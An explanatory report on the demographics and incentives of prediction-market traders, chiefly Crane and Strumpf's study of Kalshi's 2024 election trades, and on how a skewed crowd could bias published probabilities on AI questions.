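# Who Trades on Forecasting Venues, and Whether Their Beliefs Bias Forecasts about AI

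## How four forecasting venues pay, and how a skewed crowd could move a price

A forecasting venue is a website that gathers many people's expectations about a future event and publishes a single probability. Polymarket and Kalshi are exchanges where traders buy and sell contracts for money. Manifold works in much the same way, but its users trade in mana, a play currency. Metaculus users enter probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines them. Sport and elections account for much of the activity on the money exchanges, but all four venues also carry questions about AI. Typical questions are which company will have the best model on a given date, or when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks.

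Participants in forecasting venues choose to join, so they are not a random sample of the public. Some come with cryptocurrency to spend, some to bet on football, and some because they have spent years arguing about whether advanced AI will arrive soon and whether it will be dangerous. If a venue attracts mostly the last group, its AI probabilities might reflect the opinions of a subculture, though they could still be accurate. Whether the crowd's makeup biases the forecast depends on who may join, what they stake, and how the venue combines their views into one probability.

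### What users stake, and who can join

On Polymarket and Kalshi, a contract pays 1 dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who buys 100 contracts at 30 cents risks 30 dollars for a possible profit of 70 dollars, before fees. Users trade against each other rather than a bookmaker, so one side's gain is the other side's loss, less fees. On Kalshi, a trader who accepts a standing offer pays a fee of 7% of the price times one minus the price, according to the commercial site River Markets. That comes to 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract, the maximum, and about 1.1 cents on a 20-cent contract. Fees can leave small pricing errors uncorrected, because nobody profits from correcting an error smaller than the cost of the trade. Kalshi also pays interest on cash and open positions, at 3.50% a year in December 2026, to US users with an average balance of at least 250 dollars. This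 reduces their cost of holding a contract that takes years to pay out.

Polymarket runs two exchanges. In 2022 it moved offshore after settling federal charges that it ran an unregistered derivatives market. It returned to the United States at the end of 2025 with a separate exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator. Users of the international exchange must trade with cryptocurrency, while customers of Polymarket US pay in dollars and choose from a much narrower set of contracts, according to the Associated Press article *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026). The cryptocurrency requirement favours people who already own cryptocurrency or don't mind learning to use a digital wallet. The minimum age is 18, according to *Polymarket Age Requirement*, a consumer review (Pacheco, 2026).

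Geography excludes more people than age does. In June 2026 the country list in Polymarket's *Geographic Restrictions* barred orders on the international exchange from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Australia and some two dozen other places. Users in Poland, Singapore, Thailand and Taiwan could close existing positions but not open new ones. By late November Polymarket had switched to a complete block for countries under US sanctions and a close-only rule for the other restricted countries. In some countries the close-only rule covers just the website, so only residents who can write a program to trade through the programming interface may still open positions. The US restriction matters for AI questions because US-based staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may not legally use the international exchange, which has the wider range of contracts.

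The official list of eligible countries is a poor guide to where Polymarket's traders live, because many people get around the restrictions. Americans regularly found ways around the ban, the Associated Press noted. The usual tool is a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Polymarket now blocks some VPN addresses and asks some users to verify their identity, Gizmodo reported. The French gambling authority also blocked the site, and its notice, ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services*, lists Germany, Belgium, Romania, Switzerland and the Netherlands among the European countries that had already restricted or blocked prediction markets.

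Kalshi knows much more about its customers. An applicant must be at least 18 and pass a document check if asked, according to Kalshi's *Signing Up as an Individual*. Before the first trade, Kalshi collects a full name, date of birth, phone number and address. It then checks the applicant against watchlists of politically exposed people, such as members of Congress, and of people barred from trading on federal exchanges. Customers don't need a crypto wallet. According to James (2025), in *Kalshi Expands From US To 140 Countries, Announces Funding, $5 Billion Valuation*, the exchange expanded from the US to more than 140 countries in October 2025. Customers abroad can pay by debit card, cryptocurrency or a wire transfer of at least 1,000 dollars. The identity checks discourage people who want anonymity, but they also give researchers a rare record of who the traders are.

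Kalshi's age rule attracts people aged 18 to 20 because its sports contracts have been open to them, while many American states set the minimum age for sports betting at 21. *Young Kalshi users have traded an estimated $3.9B on sports* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described this as a loophole; its estimate covers users under 21 in the first eight months of 2026. In October, Kalshi responded with a default deposit limit of $2,500 a month for customers aged 18 to 20, and its chief executive said the company would accept a minimum age of 21, as EconoTimes reported in *Kalshi Plans New Safeguards as CEO Says 21-Year Trading Age Is Acceptable* (2026). In early December, a New York judge ordered the company to stop offering sports contracts to New Yorkers under 21. The order doesn't affect other contracts, according to Hughes (2026), in *Judge orders Kalshi to stop allowing under-21 New Yorkers from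 sports bets*, so New Yorkers aged 18 to 20 can still bet on which company will have the best AI model.

Manifold and Metaculus require far less of their users. A new Manifold user receives some mana and can start trading without a bank account or wallet. Mana has little or no cash value, apart from a past period when the site offered cash prizes, so the reward is a growing balance and a place in the rankings. Users also write most of the questions, and a crowd interested in AI will write many about AI. Metaculus users stake their time and reputation. The site scores each forecast once the answer is known, ranks its users, and pays prize money in some tournaments. Both venues suit people who enjoy forecasting for its own sake and have hours to spend on it, but they offer little to a professional trader, who could earn real money by trading on the same error on Kalshi.

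### From forecasts to a published number

On an exchange, a contract that trades at 35 cents implies a 35% chance of the event. Metaculus's community prediction is instead a median of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. If three people enter 10%, 20% and 60% on the same day, the community prediction is 20%, and it would still be 20% if the third person had entered 99%. On an exchange, a person with an extreme view and a large bankroll can move the price a long way.

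Resolution is the ruling on what happened, under criteria the question set in advance, and it can depend on a single word. Robinhood's *How event contracts work*, a brokerage guide, explains that "above" in a contract typically means strictly greater than. If a question requires an AI model to score above 50% on a test and the best model scores exactly 50%, the question resolves No. A trader on an AI question is therefore forecasting the ruling as well as the technology, and two venues may publish different probabilities for "AGI" simply because their criteria describe different events. Kalshi typically pays within a few hours of the ruling, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. Polymarket relies on UMA, a blockchain system in which token holders vote on disputed outcomes, and the process takes from two hours to several weeks.

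The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. We can learn little from one resolved question, because events with a true chance of 20% still happen one time in five. We need many questions to show that a venue's probabilities are consistently too high or too low, and so far few AI questions of the kind people care about most have resolved.

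### Beliefs weighted by money

After the 2024 American election, critics argued that betting markets could not be trusted because the bettors were mostly young men and very unlike the electorate. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, agree that the bettors were unrepresentative but dispute that this made the markets untrustworthy. A small model in their appendix shows what else must be true for an unrepresentative crowd to produce a wrong price.

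Suppose a trader thinks an event has probability q, and the contract costs p. In the model the trader buys λ(q − p) contracts. If the price looks too low the number is positive and the trader buys; if it looks too high the number is negative and the trader sells. The weight λ (lambda) measures how much the trader commits for a given disagreement with the price. Every contract that one person buys, another person sells, so across all traders these quantities must add up to zero. Solving for the price gives

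p = Σλq / Σλ

which is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by money. Take one trader who believes 60% and has a weight of 100, and another who believes 20% and has a weight of 300. The price is (60 + 60) / 400, or 30%. At that price the first trader wants to buy 30 contracts and the second wants to sell 30, so the market clears.

Let q* be the true probability, given everything anyone could know at the time. The error in the price is Σλ(q − q*) / Σλ, the money-weighted average of the traders' errors. This formula doesn't include age, sex or politics, so a market made up entirely of young men has the right price if their money-weighted errors cancel. Crane and Strumpf point out that if the crowd's beliefs lean one way, adding more traders of the same sort only brings the price more precisely to the wrong number.

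The make-up of the crowd affects a price only if there is both a selection gap and type dependence. The selection gap is the difference between the average trader and the average member of some reference population. Type dependence is the degree to which a trader's forecast follows from the kind of person the trader is. In the election version, traders imagine that the electorate resembles them, so a Republican in a Republican town overestimates the Republican vote. To first order, the distortion in the price is proportional to the selection gap times the type dependence times how sharply the chance of winning responds to a misjudged electorate. That response is largest in a close race. Both the gap and the dependence are weighted by the money each trader bets, so a few hundred large bettors who don't trade on their loyalties can outweigh ten thousand small ones who do.

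The appendix also has a simpler case, in which people forecast directly from their own type. This fits AI better, because a person who is worried about AI need not misjudge any electorate. The gap between the price and what a representative crowd would have set then depends on how strongly people's likelihood of taking part is correlated with their forecasts. If the people most likely to join also have the highest forecasts, the price will be higher than a representative crowd would have set.

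In a hypothetical example, an AI event has a true probability of 20%. Users worried about AI put it at 40%, and everyone else puts it at 15%. The type dependence is the 25-point gap between the groups. If worried users supply 80% of the stakes on a venue, the price is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 15, or 35%. If they supply 10%, the price is 17.5%. Each additional 10 percentage points of worried money add 2.5 points to the price, which is exactly right when worried users supply 20% of the stakes. A market that represented the public could still be wrong. If 60% of the public were worried, it would price the event at 30%.

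Suppose next that unbiased traders, who put the event at 20%, enter the first market and supply half the money. The price falls from 35% to 27.5%, which halves the error. In this model, unbiased money reduces the error but never fully removes it, and these traders would need to supply about 93% of the money to cut it to one percentage point.

Real prices can depart from this benchmark, as Crane and Strumpf acknowledge. The economist Charles Manski showed in 2006 that a price need not equal the average belief if each trader has a fixed budget and spends it entirely on whichever side looks cheap. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied in the same year that the price does equal the average belief if cautious traders stake more of their wealth the larger the mispricing they see. Because the choice of assumption affects the price, the table applies both the money-weighted average and Manski's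 rule to the AI example. It also includes a plain median of the kind Metaculus uses, treating the same percentages as shares of people instead of money.

| Crowd | Money-weighted average | Fixed budgets (Manski) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% worried, 20% others | 35% | 40% | 40% |
| 10% worried, 90% others | 17.5% | 15% | 15% |
| 40% worried, 10% others, 50% unbiased | 27.5% | 40% | 20% |

In the last row, the same crowd produces published numbers that range across the columns from exactly right to double the true value. Under fixed budgets, the unbiased traders fail to correct the price, because the worried users' money buys as many Yes contracts at 40 cents as everyone else's money buys No contracts at 60 cents. Under the median, the unbiased group decides the result, but only because it is half the crowd and sits in the middle. The first two rows show the weakness of a median, which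 is that a clear majority of one type sets the number outright. Real exchanges probably lie between the first two columns, since few people bet everything they have on one contract.

The usual reason for optimism about exchanges is the marginal-trader hypothesis, which Robert Forsythe and colleagues proposed in 1992 to explain why a small university market in Iowa forecast elections well with a narrow pool of traders. On this view, the average participant has ordinary biases, but a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price. In the model, that group has nearly all the weight. This is plausible, since traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume in Kalshi's 2024 election markets, although volume is not quite the same as weight because active traders buy and sell the same contracts repeatedly. Crane and Strumpf argue that repetition produces the concentration.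 People who buy their favourite at any price lose money on average and gradually leave, while people who judge prices well end up with more to trade. A limit on stakes interferes with this process because it stops good traders from building up weight, and a contract that takes ten years to resolve also interferes with it.

### Wanting an outcome and expecting it

The election debate was mostly about what traders want. A crowd has a preference skew if it leans towards wanting one outcome, and a belief skew if it leans towards expecting one. A crowd can have one skew without the other. For example, a Democrat can expect a Republican to win and buy the Republican's contract. The Democrat's politics affect the price only through expressive trading, which means buying an outcome to show support whatever the price, or if wishful thinking has already biased their forecast.

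Even professionals sometimes engage in wishful thinking. Crane and Strumpf cite work by Benjamin Kay and colleagues, which found that Republican-affiliated economists publish higher growth forecasts when a Republican is president, and that their forecasts become less accurate. Kalshi's traders, who have money at stake, predict inflation and unemployment figures at least as well as a standard survey of economists. This is decent evidence that financial stakes reduce the effect of people's preferences on their forecasts.

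People join communities that discuss advanced AI because they already expect it to come quickly or to be dangerous, and they bring that expectation to forecasting sites. Type dependence is then high almost by definition, because the "type" is a belief about the question being forecast. Traders' preferences may even oppose their beliefs. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe doesn't want one, and would sell the catastrophe contract if they traded on wishful thinking. An employee of an AI company may both want and expect rapid progress, and their trades alone would not show whether desire or expectation drove them.

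Evidence that preferences do not reach prices therefore does not show that AI forecasts are unbiased. In the example, every worried user was sincere and nobody traded to express a preference, yet the price was 15 points too high. A skew in beliefs does not prove that the price is wrong, either. People who follow AI closely may expect more of it because they know more, and in that case the sceptics pull the price away from the truth.

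Having money at stake also restrains the two skews differently. Someone who buys a favourite candidate at any price is paying for the pleasure of it and may stop after a few losses. But a trader who puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 60% and buys the contract at 35 cents is trading for profit, as the theory says a good trader should. If that belief is wrong, the profit motive gives the trader no reason to stop buying until the price moves against the position or the contract resolves.

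## Kalshi's election traders in 2024

Through the autumn of 2024, prediction markets put Donald Trump's chance of winning the American presidential election 5 to 10 percentage points above the leading poll-based models. Many commentators attributed the gap to who was betting. In June, Fortune (2024) had already suggested that Polymarket's bettors might be a skewed sample, because people in the crypto business seemed to favour Trump. In October the election forecaster Nate Silver, then a paid adviser to Polymarket, wrote that its "crypto-adjacent user base has become more Trump-leaning". After the election Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, dismissed the bettors as "mostly young males" who could never represent the electorate. It repeated the criticism in its *Prediction Markets Fact Sheet* (2026), adding that these young men are unusually willing to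 take risks.

Rothschild and Sethi (2015) had already warned that prediction-market traders are predominantly young and male and include many people who cannot vote in the election they bet on. They also worried about wealth, because prices lean towards the beliefs of the traders with the most money to stake. Those traders need not be the best informed, although successful traders do build up larger budgets over time. The remark about age and sex was a general caution, not a finding from their own study. That study, *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (2016), measured volume, holding times and profits for 6,300 accounts on the now defunct exchange Intrade, but did not cover who the traders were.

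In October 2024 the statistician Harry Crane agreed in Fortune (2024) that the markets had a "skewed demographic" but did not think it mattered, pointing out that Betfair and Kalshi, which did not depend on cryptocurrency, showed much the same odds as Polymarket. Two years later he and the economist Koleman Strumpf used Kalshi's trading records to test whether the skew mattered.

### Who the traders were

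Kalshi gave Crane and Strumpf anonymized data on its election trades from 4 October 2024, when it first listed the contracts, to election day on 5 November. Users bought $338 million of contracts, 63% of it in the last five days. The data included ages and home zip codes but not party registrations, and the researchers imputed sex for about 80% of users. To estimate political leaning, they used 2024 precinct results to assign each trader the Republican vote share in their home zip code. They also grouped traders by number of trades, reasoning that someone who trades once behaves much like a voter, while someone who trades thousands of times is watching the market constantly or running an algorithm.

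The critics were right about who was trading. Men made up 86% of the traders and supplied 97% of the dollar volume. Half the traders were under 30, compared with a fifth of voting-age citizens, and only 8% were 50 or older.

Kalshi's traders, however, lived in less Republican areas than Americans overall. The average American lived in a zip code that voted 49.3% Republican, compared with 44.8% for the average Kalshi trader and 27.7% for the average dollar traded. The selection gap was therefore 4.5 points by trader and 21.6 points by volume. One per cent of zip codes supplied 77% of the volume, and traders clustered in cities such as New York, San Francisco and Chicago. Yet 60% of the money went to Republican positions, meaning contracts that pay out if a Republican wins or a Democrat loses. If these traders had backed the party their neighbours voted for, they would have pushed Trump's price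 down.

Men on Kalshi showed no clear tendency to bet more heavily on Republicans than women did, even though men voted for Trump by 55% to 43%. Among people with ten or fewer trades, men put a smaller share of their money on Republicans than women did, and among more active traders the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Among users with two to ten trades, those under 30 put 58% of their money on Republican positions, compared with 43% for those aged 45 and over. Crane and Strumpf treat this as evidence against expressive trading, because voters under 30 leaned Democratic. Their reasoning holds only if young Kalshi users shared the politics of young Americans in general, and the original complaint was that they did not. Among people with more than 100 trades, the age gap was 9 points, which could be chance (its t-statistic was 1.6, below the usual threshold of 2).

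### Whether trades followed local politics

Crane and Strumpf estimated type dependence by comparing Republican and Democratic traders, but they didn't know each trader's party. They therefore split each trader between the parties according to the local vote, so a trader in a zip code that voted 80–20 for Trump counts as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. If w is a trader's Republican fraction and y is the share of the trader's money on Republican positions, the Republican average is Σwy / Σw and the Democratic average is Σ(1 − w)y / Σ(1 − w). The partisan gap is the Republican average minus the Democratic average. To estimate the version of the gap that bears on prices, they also weighted each trader by dollars.

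Mixed neighbourhoods shrink the measured gap between Republicans and Democrats, so a gap of 7 points can reflect a much larger difference between individuals. Suppose there are only two traders, with equal stakes. One lives where 80% vote Republican and puts everything on Trump, and the other lives where 40% vote Republican and puts everything on Harris. The average share staked on Trump is 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%, when weighted by the local Republican vote, and 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%, when weighted by the Democratic vote. The measured gap is therefore 42 points, although the two traders' own shares differ by 100 points.

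The gap should be about the same however often people trade if they buy the outcome they want, but should shrink as they trade more if they trade for profit. The table shows the results, with purchase shares calculated from the paper's dollar totals.

| Trades per user | Share of users | Share of gross volume | Share of presidential purchases | Presidential money on Trump | Partisan gap, all election markets |
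|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.1% | 2% | 27% | 6.8 points |
| 2–10 | 57% | 1.9% | 20% | 56% | 6.9 points |
| 11–100 | 24% | 4.7% | 23% | 59% | 4.5 points |
| More than 100 | 5% | 93% | 55% | 65% | −0.2 points |

The gap between residents of Republican and Democratic areas disappears among the most active traders. To check that mixed neighbourhoods were not hiding a gap among these traders, Crane and Strumpf looked only at zip codes that voted more than 75% or less than 25% Republican. In those zip codes, the gap was 31 points for users with one trade, 37 points for those with two to ten trades, and −2.5 points for those with more than 100.

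The decline is convincing, but the near-zero estimate for the most active traders is imprecise. Only 441 of them lived in the heavily Republican areas, so the estimate of −2.5 points has a standard error of about 6 points. In a regression that also accounts for sex and age, moving from an entirely Democratic to an entirely Republican zip code raises the Republican share of a one-trade user's money by 51 points. For the most active group the estimate is 8 points, with a 95% interval from −3 to 24, so the link to local politics could be nearly half as strong for them as for one-trade users. The most active traders also show a partisan gap of 5.6 points when each trader is weighted equally instead of by dollars.

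People who traded only once put 73% of their presidential money on Kamala Harris, who trailed in the market and lost. This may be expressive trading, since buying a preferred candidate's contract once is much like voting. Local politics explains little of the tilt towards Harris, which ran across the whole country. Even in Republican areas, this group averaged only 32% on Republican positions.

Crane and Strumpf therefore think a preference for longshots is at least as good an explanation. Casual bettors tend to overpay for outcomes with a small chance and a large payout. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, found this bias across more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts. It was stronger among people who accept a standing offer than among people who post one. However, Harris was priced at around 40 cents, which did not make her much of a longshot.

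Losses may also have helped determine who ended up in the one-trade group. Kalshi's prices showed a tied race early in October and Trump above 60% by the end of the month, according to The Washington Times (2024). Someone who bought Harris early may have quit after one trade as the contract fell, while someone who bought Trump had a profit to reinvest and moved into a more active group. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge this kind of sorting when they discuss returns. One-trade users lost 56 cents for every dollar they traded, the worst result of any group, but they would have looked like the best forecasters on the exchange if Harris had won.

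### Whose money set the price

Crane and Strumpf's case depends on the most active traders having set the price, and their main evidence is that these traders made up 93% of volume, counting both purchases and sales. In the paper's tables of purchases alone, the same traders supplied about 55% of the money on the two presidential contracts and 63% across all contracts that favour a party. Less active traders therefore supplied about 45% and 37% of the money, compared with 7% of the volume.

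Repeated trading doesn't easily explain so large a difference. Users with two to ten trades bought at least $42 million of contracts, which could be 1.9% of gross volume only if gross volume exceeded $2 billion. Total purchases were $338 million. Crane and Strumpf don't reconcile the two sets of figures, but they call purchases the natural measure of where people committed new money. That makes 55% or 63% the better guide to who moved the price.

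Casual traders' politics could have had more influence than the 93% suggests. Crane and Strumpf pooled all traders, weighted them by dollars and compared people with similar levels of activity. They found that a 10-point increase in the local Republican vote was associated with a 3-point increase in the share of money on Republican positions. The net effect of geography was still small. When they reweighted the trades so that every location counted in proportion to its population, the Republican share rose from 58.5% to 60.2%. If the traders' home areas biased Kalshi's price at all, the bias was slight and favoured Harris.

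About four-fifths of the most active people's volume came from two-sided traders, who hold substantial positions on both sides of a contract, typically to profit from price movements. (The paper's threshold is 10% of a trader's money on the smaller side.) Their partisan gap was −1.3 points, indistinguishable from zero. Among one-sided traders, who took a view on the outcome, the link with local politics remained even for those with more than 100 trades. The gap in this group was 4.8 points overall and 20 points in the strongly partisan zip codes, both statistically significant.

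Crane and Strumpf argue that there is enough two-sided money to keep politics out of the price. But a two-sided trader may have no opinion about the election. Someone who offers to buy Trump contracts at 58 cents and sell them at 60 earns the difference, and raises both quotes if there are more buyers than sellers. If the buyers are partisan, the price then reflects their bias. Two-sided traders correct a biased price only when they compare it with something else, such as a poll, a model or another exchange.

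The paper's test of the prices people paid does not settle this. Two-sided traders with more than 100 trades paid prices implying that 51.4% of their positions would win, and 50.7% did. A balanced set of positions gives nearly the same result at any price, so the close match doesn't show that the price was fair. Someone who buys Trump at 60 cents and Harris at 40 pays prices that imply an average win rate of 50%, and exactly one of the two wins. The result would be the same if Trump had cost 45 cents and Harris 55. The test can detect poor timing but not a price that was too high or too low all month.

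Election traders can compare a contract's price with opinion polls and with prices on other markets. Kalshi's prices moved closely with those of Polymarket, Betfair and British bookmakers, and Crane and Strumpf accept that they cannot tell which venue moved first. Polymarket's Trump price averaged 2.4 points above Kalshi's while a single trader built a position of more than $30 million on Polymarket. The agreement between exchanges that Crane cited in 2024 is weaker evidence than it seemed, because traders who copy prices from one exchange to another would also produce it. A contract on AGI has no opinion polls and fewer large markets to compare it with, so a trader with no view of their own has less information to rely on.

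Location may also be an unreliable indicator of the heaviest traders' politics. Crane and Strumpf checked their method against accounts on PredictIt, a small academic exchange, where the share of registered Republicans rises almost one for one with the local Republican vote. But PredictIt blocks automated trading and limits each person to one account (Schmitz and Rothschild 2019, *Understanding market functionality and trading success*), so its accounts belong to individuals. On Kalshi, roughly 400 accounts made more than 5,000 trades each. If some of them belong to trading firms, the vote in the area around a firm's office is very weak evidence of its traders' beliefs.

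### How accurate the price was

Kalshi beat the poll-based models in the presidential race. From 7 October to election day, Polymarket had the best average Brier score (0.166), followed by Betfair (0.176), British bookmakers (0.179) and Kalshi (0.185). Silver's model scored 0.241, and FiveThirtyEight's and The Economist's models both scored 0.252.

These scores reflect a single election result. Trump won, so the forecast that gave him the highest probability scored best. A constant 57% forecast for Trump scores (1 − 0.57)², or 0.185, the same as Kalshi, and a constant 50% scores 0.25, about the same as the models' score. If Harris had won, the order would have reversed. The seven battleground states add little evidence, because Trump carried all of them and polling errors in one state tend to recur in the others. The same problem affects the paper's profit test, in which a trader who believed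 The Economist's model bet against Kalshi's national price by buying Harris every day and lost everything.

Congressional races are more informative because each party won some of them. In 19 Senate races, Kalshi and Polymarket both scored 0.090, FiveThirtyEight 0.094 and The Economist 0.108 (lower is better). In 24 House districts, FiveThirtyEight did clearly better than Kalshi, scoring 0.192 to Kalshi's 0.241. Kalshi opened those House contracts only six days before the election, and they attracted $236,000 in total, compared with $168 million for the two main presidential contracts.

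Crane and Strumpf find the House result consistent with their account, in which people correct a price only if they can make enough money by doing so. They also admit that six days is too short to rule out an unusually bad week. If they are right about the cause, the accuracy of the presidential market is a poor guide to how accurate small markets are on any subject, including AI.

### PredictIt and the effect of a cap

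If profit-seeking traders remove bias by betting heavily, limiting their bets should leave prices more biased. PredictIt let each trader invest at most $850 in a contract. In the blog discussion *How good are election prediction markets?* (2022), David Rothschild wrote that the political right dominated PredictIt's comment section. He thought this mattered more because of the cap, since a very confident trader could not "swoop in and correct" a biased price, and the price stayed closer to the average trader's view.

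For PredictIt's 2016 presidential market, Crane and Strumpf had traders' voter registrations and donation records instead of zip codes. Of the traders whose sex they knew, 92% were men, an even higher share than on Kalshi. Trump shares made up 58% of the shares that registered Republicans bought and 36% of those that registered Democrats bought. This 22-point gap is several times the partisan gaps on Kalshi, and Crane and Strumpf take it as a sign that the profit motive has less effect when the amount traders can invest is capped.

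The comparison is uneven, however, because the Kalshi traders are grouped by zip code, which shrinks the gaps between them. Even so, casual traders in strongly partisan areas differed by 31 to 37 points, more than the registered partisans on PredictIt did. The PredictIt figure also comes from only 178 Democrats and 61 Republicans, who bought about 22% of the shares. Most of the other shares went to people with no recorded party or a minor one, who put 59% on Trump.

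Surprisingly, users who appeared in donation records as Hillary Clinton donors bought Trump contracts more heavily than otherwise similar users did. Crane and Strumpf interpret this as insurance, because a Clinton supporter who holds Trump contracts gets some money if he wins. This is another way for preferences to affect trading, and it lowers the price of the outcome people want. Someone who dreads rapid AI progress might buy a contract that pays if it happens, for the same reason.

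PredictIt's prices in 2024 only partly fit the explanation based on its cap. Its average Trump probability in the final month was 53%, between the models at 50–51% and the uncapped exchanges at 57–60%, and its Brier score of 0.219 also fell in between. But if the crowd leaned right, as Rothschild's remark about the comments suggests, and the cap kept that bias in the prices, PredictIt should have priced Trump higher than the other exchanges did, and it priced him lower. Perhaps the commenters differ from the traders, or the crowd changed after 2022. In the few other contests where Crane and Strumpf could compare PredictIt and Kalshi on the same days, PredictIt's scores were only slightly worse, at 0.193 to Kalshi's 0.182 in Georgia and Wisconsin and 0.119 to 0.117 in two Senate races.

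Fees, as well as the cap, discouraged traders from correcting prices on PredictIt. Sethi (2016) noticed that the exchange's prices implied a 108% chance that somebody would win the presidency. A trader could bet against all three listed outcomes for $1.96 and be certain of getting $2.00 back, but fees removed the profit, and the error persisted. Schmitz and Rothschild found that the fees and trading restrictions together kept returns too low to attract anyone but small retail traders. Comparing PredictIt with Kalshi therefore measures the combined effect of the cap, fees and other restrictions, and the effect of the cap alone remains uncertain. *Limits to Arbitrage and Prediction Market Efficiency* (Zitzewitz, 2026) examines the cap's effect on prices.

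Some evidence goes against the cap account. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* reports Clinton and Huang's finding that 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. This shows that a capped exchange can have a good record, but not that caps help, because the exchanges listed different contests and one with more lopsided races would beat chance more often.

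The Iowa Electronic Markets, which cap each trader's total investment at $500, are another example. Gruca and Rietz (2023) found many biased, mistake-prone traders in Iowa's 2020 presidential market, along with a smaller and much more rational group that set prices. The low cap evidently did not prevent such a group from forming.

### New York in 1900 and the longer record

The third group Crane and Strumpf study is the New Yorkers who bet openly on presidential elections from the 1880s to the 1940s, mostly on the kerb outside the stock exchange. Newspapers printed the names and stakes of large bettors, and Crane and Strumpf matched 80 people named in reports on the 1900 election to that year's census. All 80 were men, and 44% were bankers or brokers, compared with 0.6% of the city's men. Their median age was 41, compared with 32 for the city's males aged 15 and over. Kalshi's traders, by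 contrast, were much younger than the electorate. Although their bettors were unrepresentative of the city, New York's markets picked the winner of every presidential election but one between 1884 and 1940.

This shows that a narrow crowd can forecast well, and that it need not be narrow in any particular way. The sample can't explain why, because it doesn't record how each bettor's politics related to his bets. It also includes only people whose bets were large enough for newspapers to report. People with less money bet on the same election for forfeits, such as pushing a peanut up a hill or wheeling the winner down Broadway in a wheelbarrow. According to Crane and Strumpf, these bettors came largely from the groups missing from the money markets, so the need for capital, rather than a lack of interest, kept the betting crowd narrow.

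Markets have done worse in other elections. Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* cites the 2020 presidential markets, which showed clear signs of irrational and biased pricing despite having many participants. A single election, good or bad, cannot establish whether markets lean a particular way on average.

In *Are Prediction Markets Politically Biased?* (2026), Zitzewitz used returns from 1880 to 2025 to test whether bettors regularly overpaid for candidates on one side of politics. If they did, anyone who kept buying that side would lose money over many elections. According to Crane and Strumpf's summary, he found no evidence that either left-leaning or right-leaning candidates were overpriced. In recent elections, he also found no overpricing related to the candidates' demographic characteristics.

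Zitzewitz's result is stronger evidence against a lasting political bias than anything from 2024 alone, although errors in opposite directions could cancel out over such a long period. He had no data on individual traders, so he could not tell whether they were politically balanced or whether they leaned one way without biasing the price. We know that Kalshi's traders in 2024 leaned one way.

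## Who trades on Polymarket and Kalshi in 2026

Combined trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $4.7 billion in November 2024, the month of the election, to $53 billion in July 2026. It doubled between May and July 2026, mostly because of sport (Radde, 2026, *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July*). Most of the evidence on the newer users is less complete than Kalshi's 2024 records. Polymarket's public blockchain data show every trade but don't identify the traders, and the surveys that describe people don't cover their trades.

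Many traders may be new to trading crypto, even on Polymarket, although commentators often describe Polymarket and Kalshi traders as crypto-native professionals and gamblers. *Prediction Markets Are Attracting Users Who Never Become Traders* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that Bitget Wallet, which makes crypto wallets, studied 857,000 active Polymarket users over 90 days and found that 60% had never traded on a blockchain before. That share may be too high, because an experienced crypto trader who opens a new wallet for Polymarket looks like a newcomer. An audience study summarised by AlienWP found that prediction-market users are 90% men and engage with crypto three times as much as the average person. That level of engagement is compatible with Bitget Wallet's finding, since people can follow crypto without trading it.

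### The typical account

Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) is the best description of ordinary Polymarket users. It followed 11,989 accounts from 7 May to 19 June. The median user made 46 trades on 10 different days, and the average trade was worth $6.50. Most accounts won or lost less than $100 over the six weeks, and the typical result was a loss of under $2. About a quarter of accounts made fewer than 10 trades, and 11% made 1,000 or more.

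Those very active accounts traded on 39 of the 42 days, but their average trade was only about $6. The typical account lost around $140, while 33% lost over $1,000 and 27% gained over $1,000. On Kalshi in 2024, by contrast, Crane and Strumpf found the best returns among people with more than 5,000 trades. Frequent trading is therefore an unreliable sign of skill, and a market with many active accounts may still be mispriced.

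The researchers collected the 4,000 most recent trades on each of ten busy events. These trades came from 16,836 accounts, of which 11,989 were active in the following weeks. The method favours frequent traders, because someone who trades a hundred times a day is much more likely to appear among the latest trades than someone who buys once and waits. The true median account is therefore probably less active than the one in the study. The sample also leaves out Kalshi and Polymarket's American exchange, and it counts a person with several accounts several times. The six weeks overlapped with the World Cup and the NBA Finals, which probably made sports bettors look busier than usual.

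Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) lists the ten events, which included three sports matches, the price of Bitcoin, a ceasefire with Iran, the number of Elon Musk's tweets and the question "Which company has the best AI model end of April?" A tenth of the trades used to find accounts therefore came from an AI question, but Pew didn't publish separate results for the accounts found through it.

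### How many Americans trade

Survey estimates of how many Americans use prediction markets vary widely. In March 2026, the polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,000 adults and found that 12% had traded at least once on platforms like Kalshi or Polymarket, and about 5% traded at least monthly (*Nearly nine in ten have never traded on event-contract platforms*, 2026). SSRS, another polling firm, found that 5% of adults, and 11% of men aged 18 to 34, use prediction markets to trade on sport. But in *Who Reports Using Polymarket?* (2026), Huang and Dahlke found that 15.7% of respondents to a May survey, published in August, reported using Polymarket, which is only one of these platforms.

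The SSRS figure is lower partly because it covers only sport. The other two are harder to reconcile. Both come from Verasight's panel, yet more people reported using one platform in May than reported in March that they had ever traded on any such platform. Sampling error could account for much of a 3-point difference between surveys of 1,000 people. The wording also matters because someone who looks up election odds on Polymarket might reasonably say they "use" it without ever having traded.

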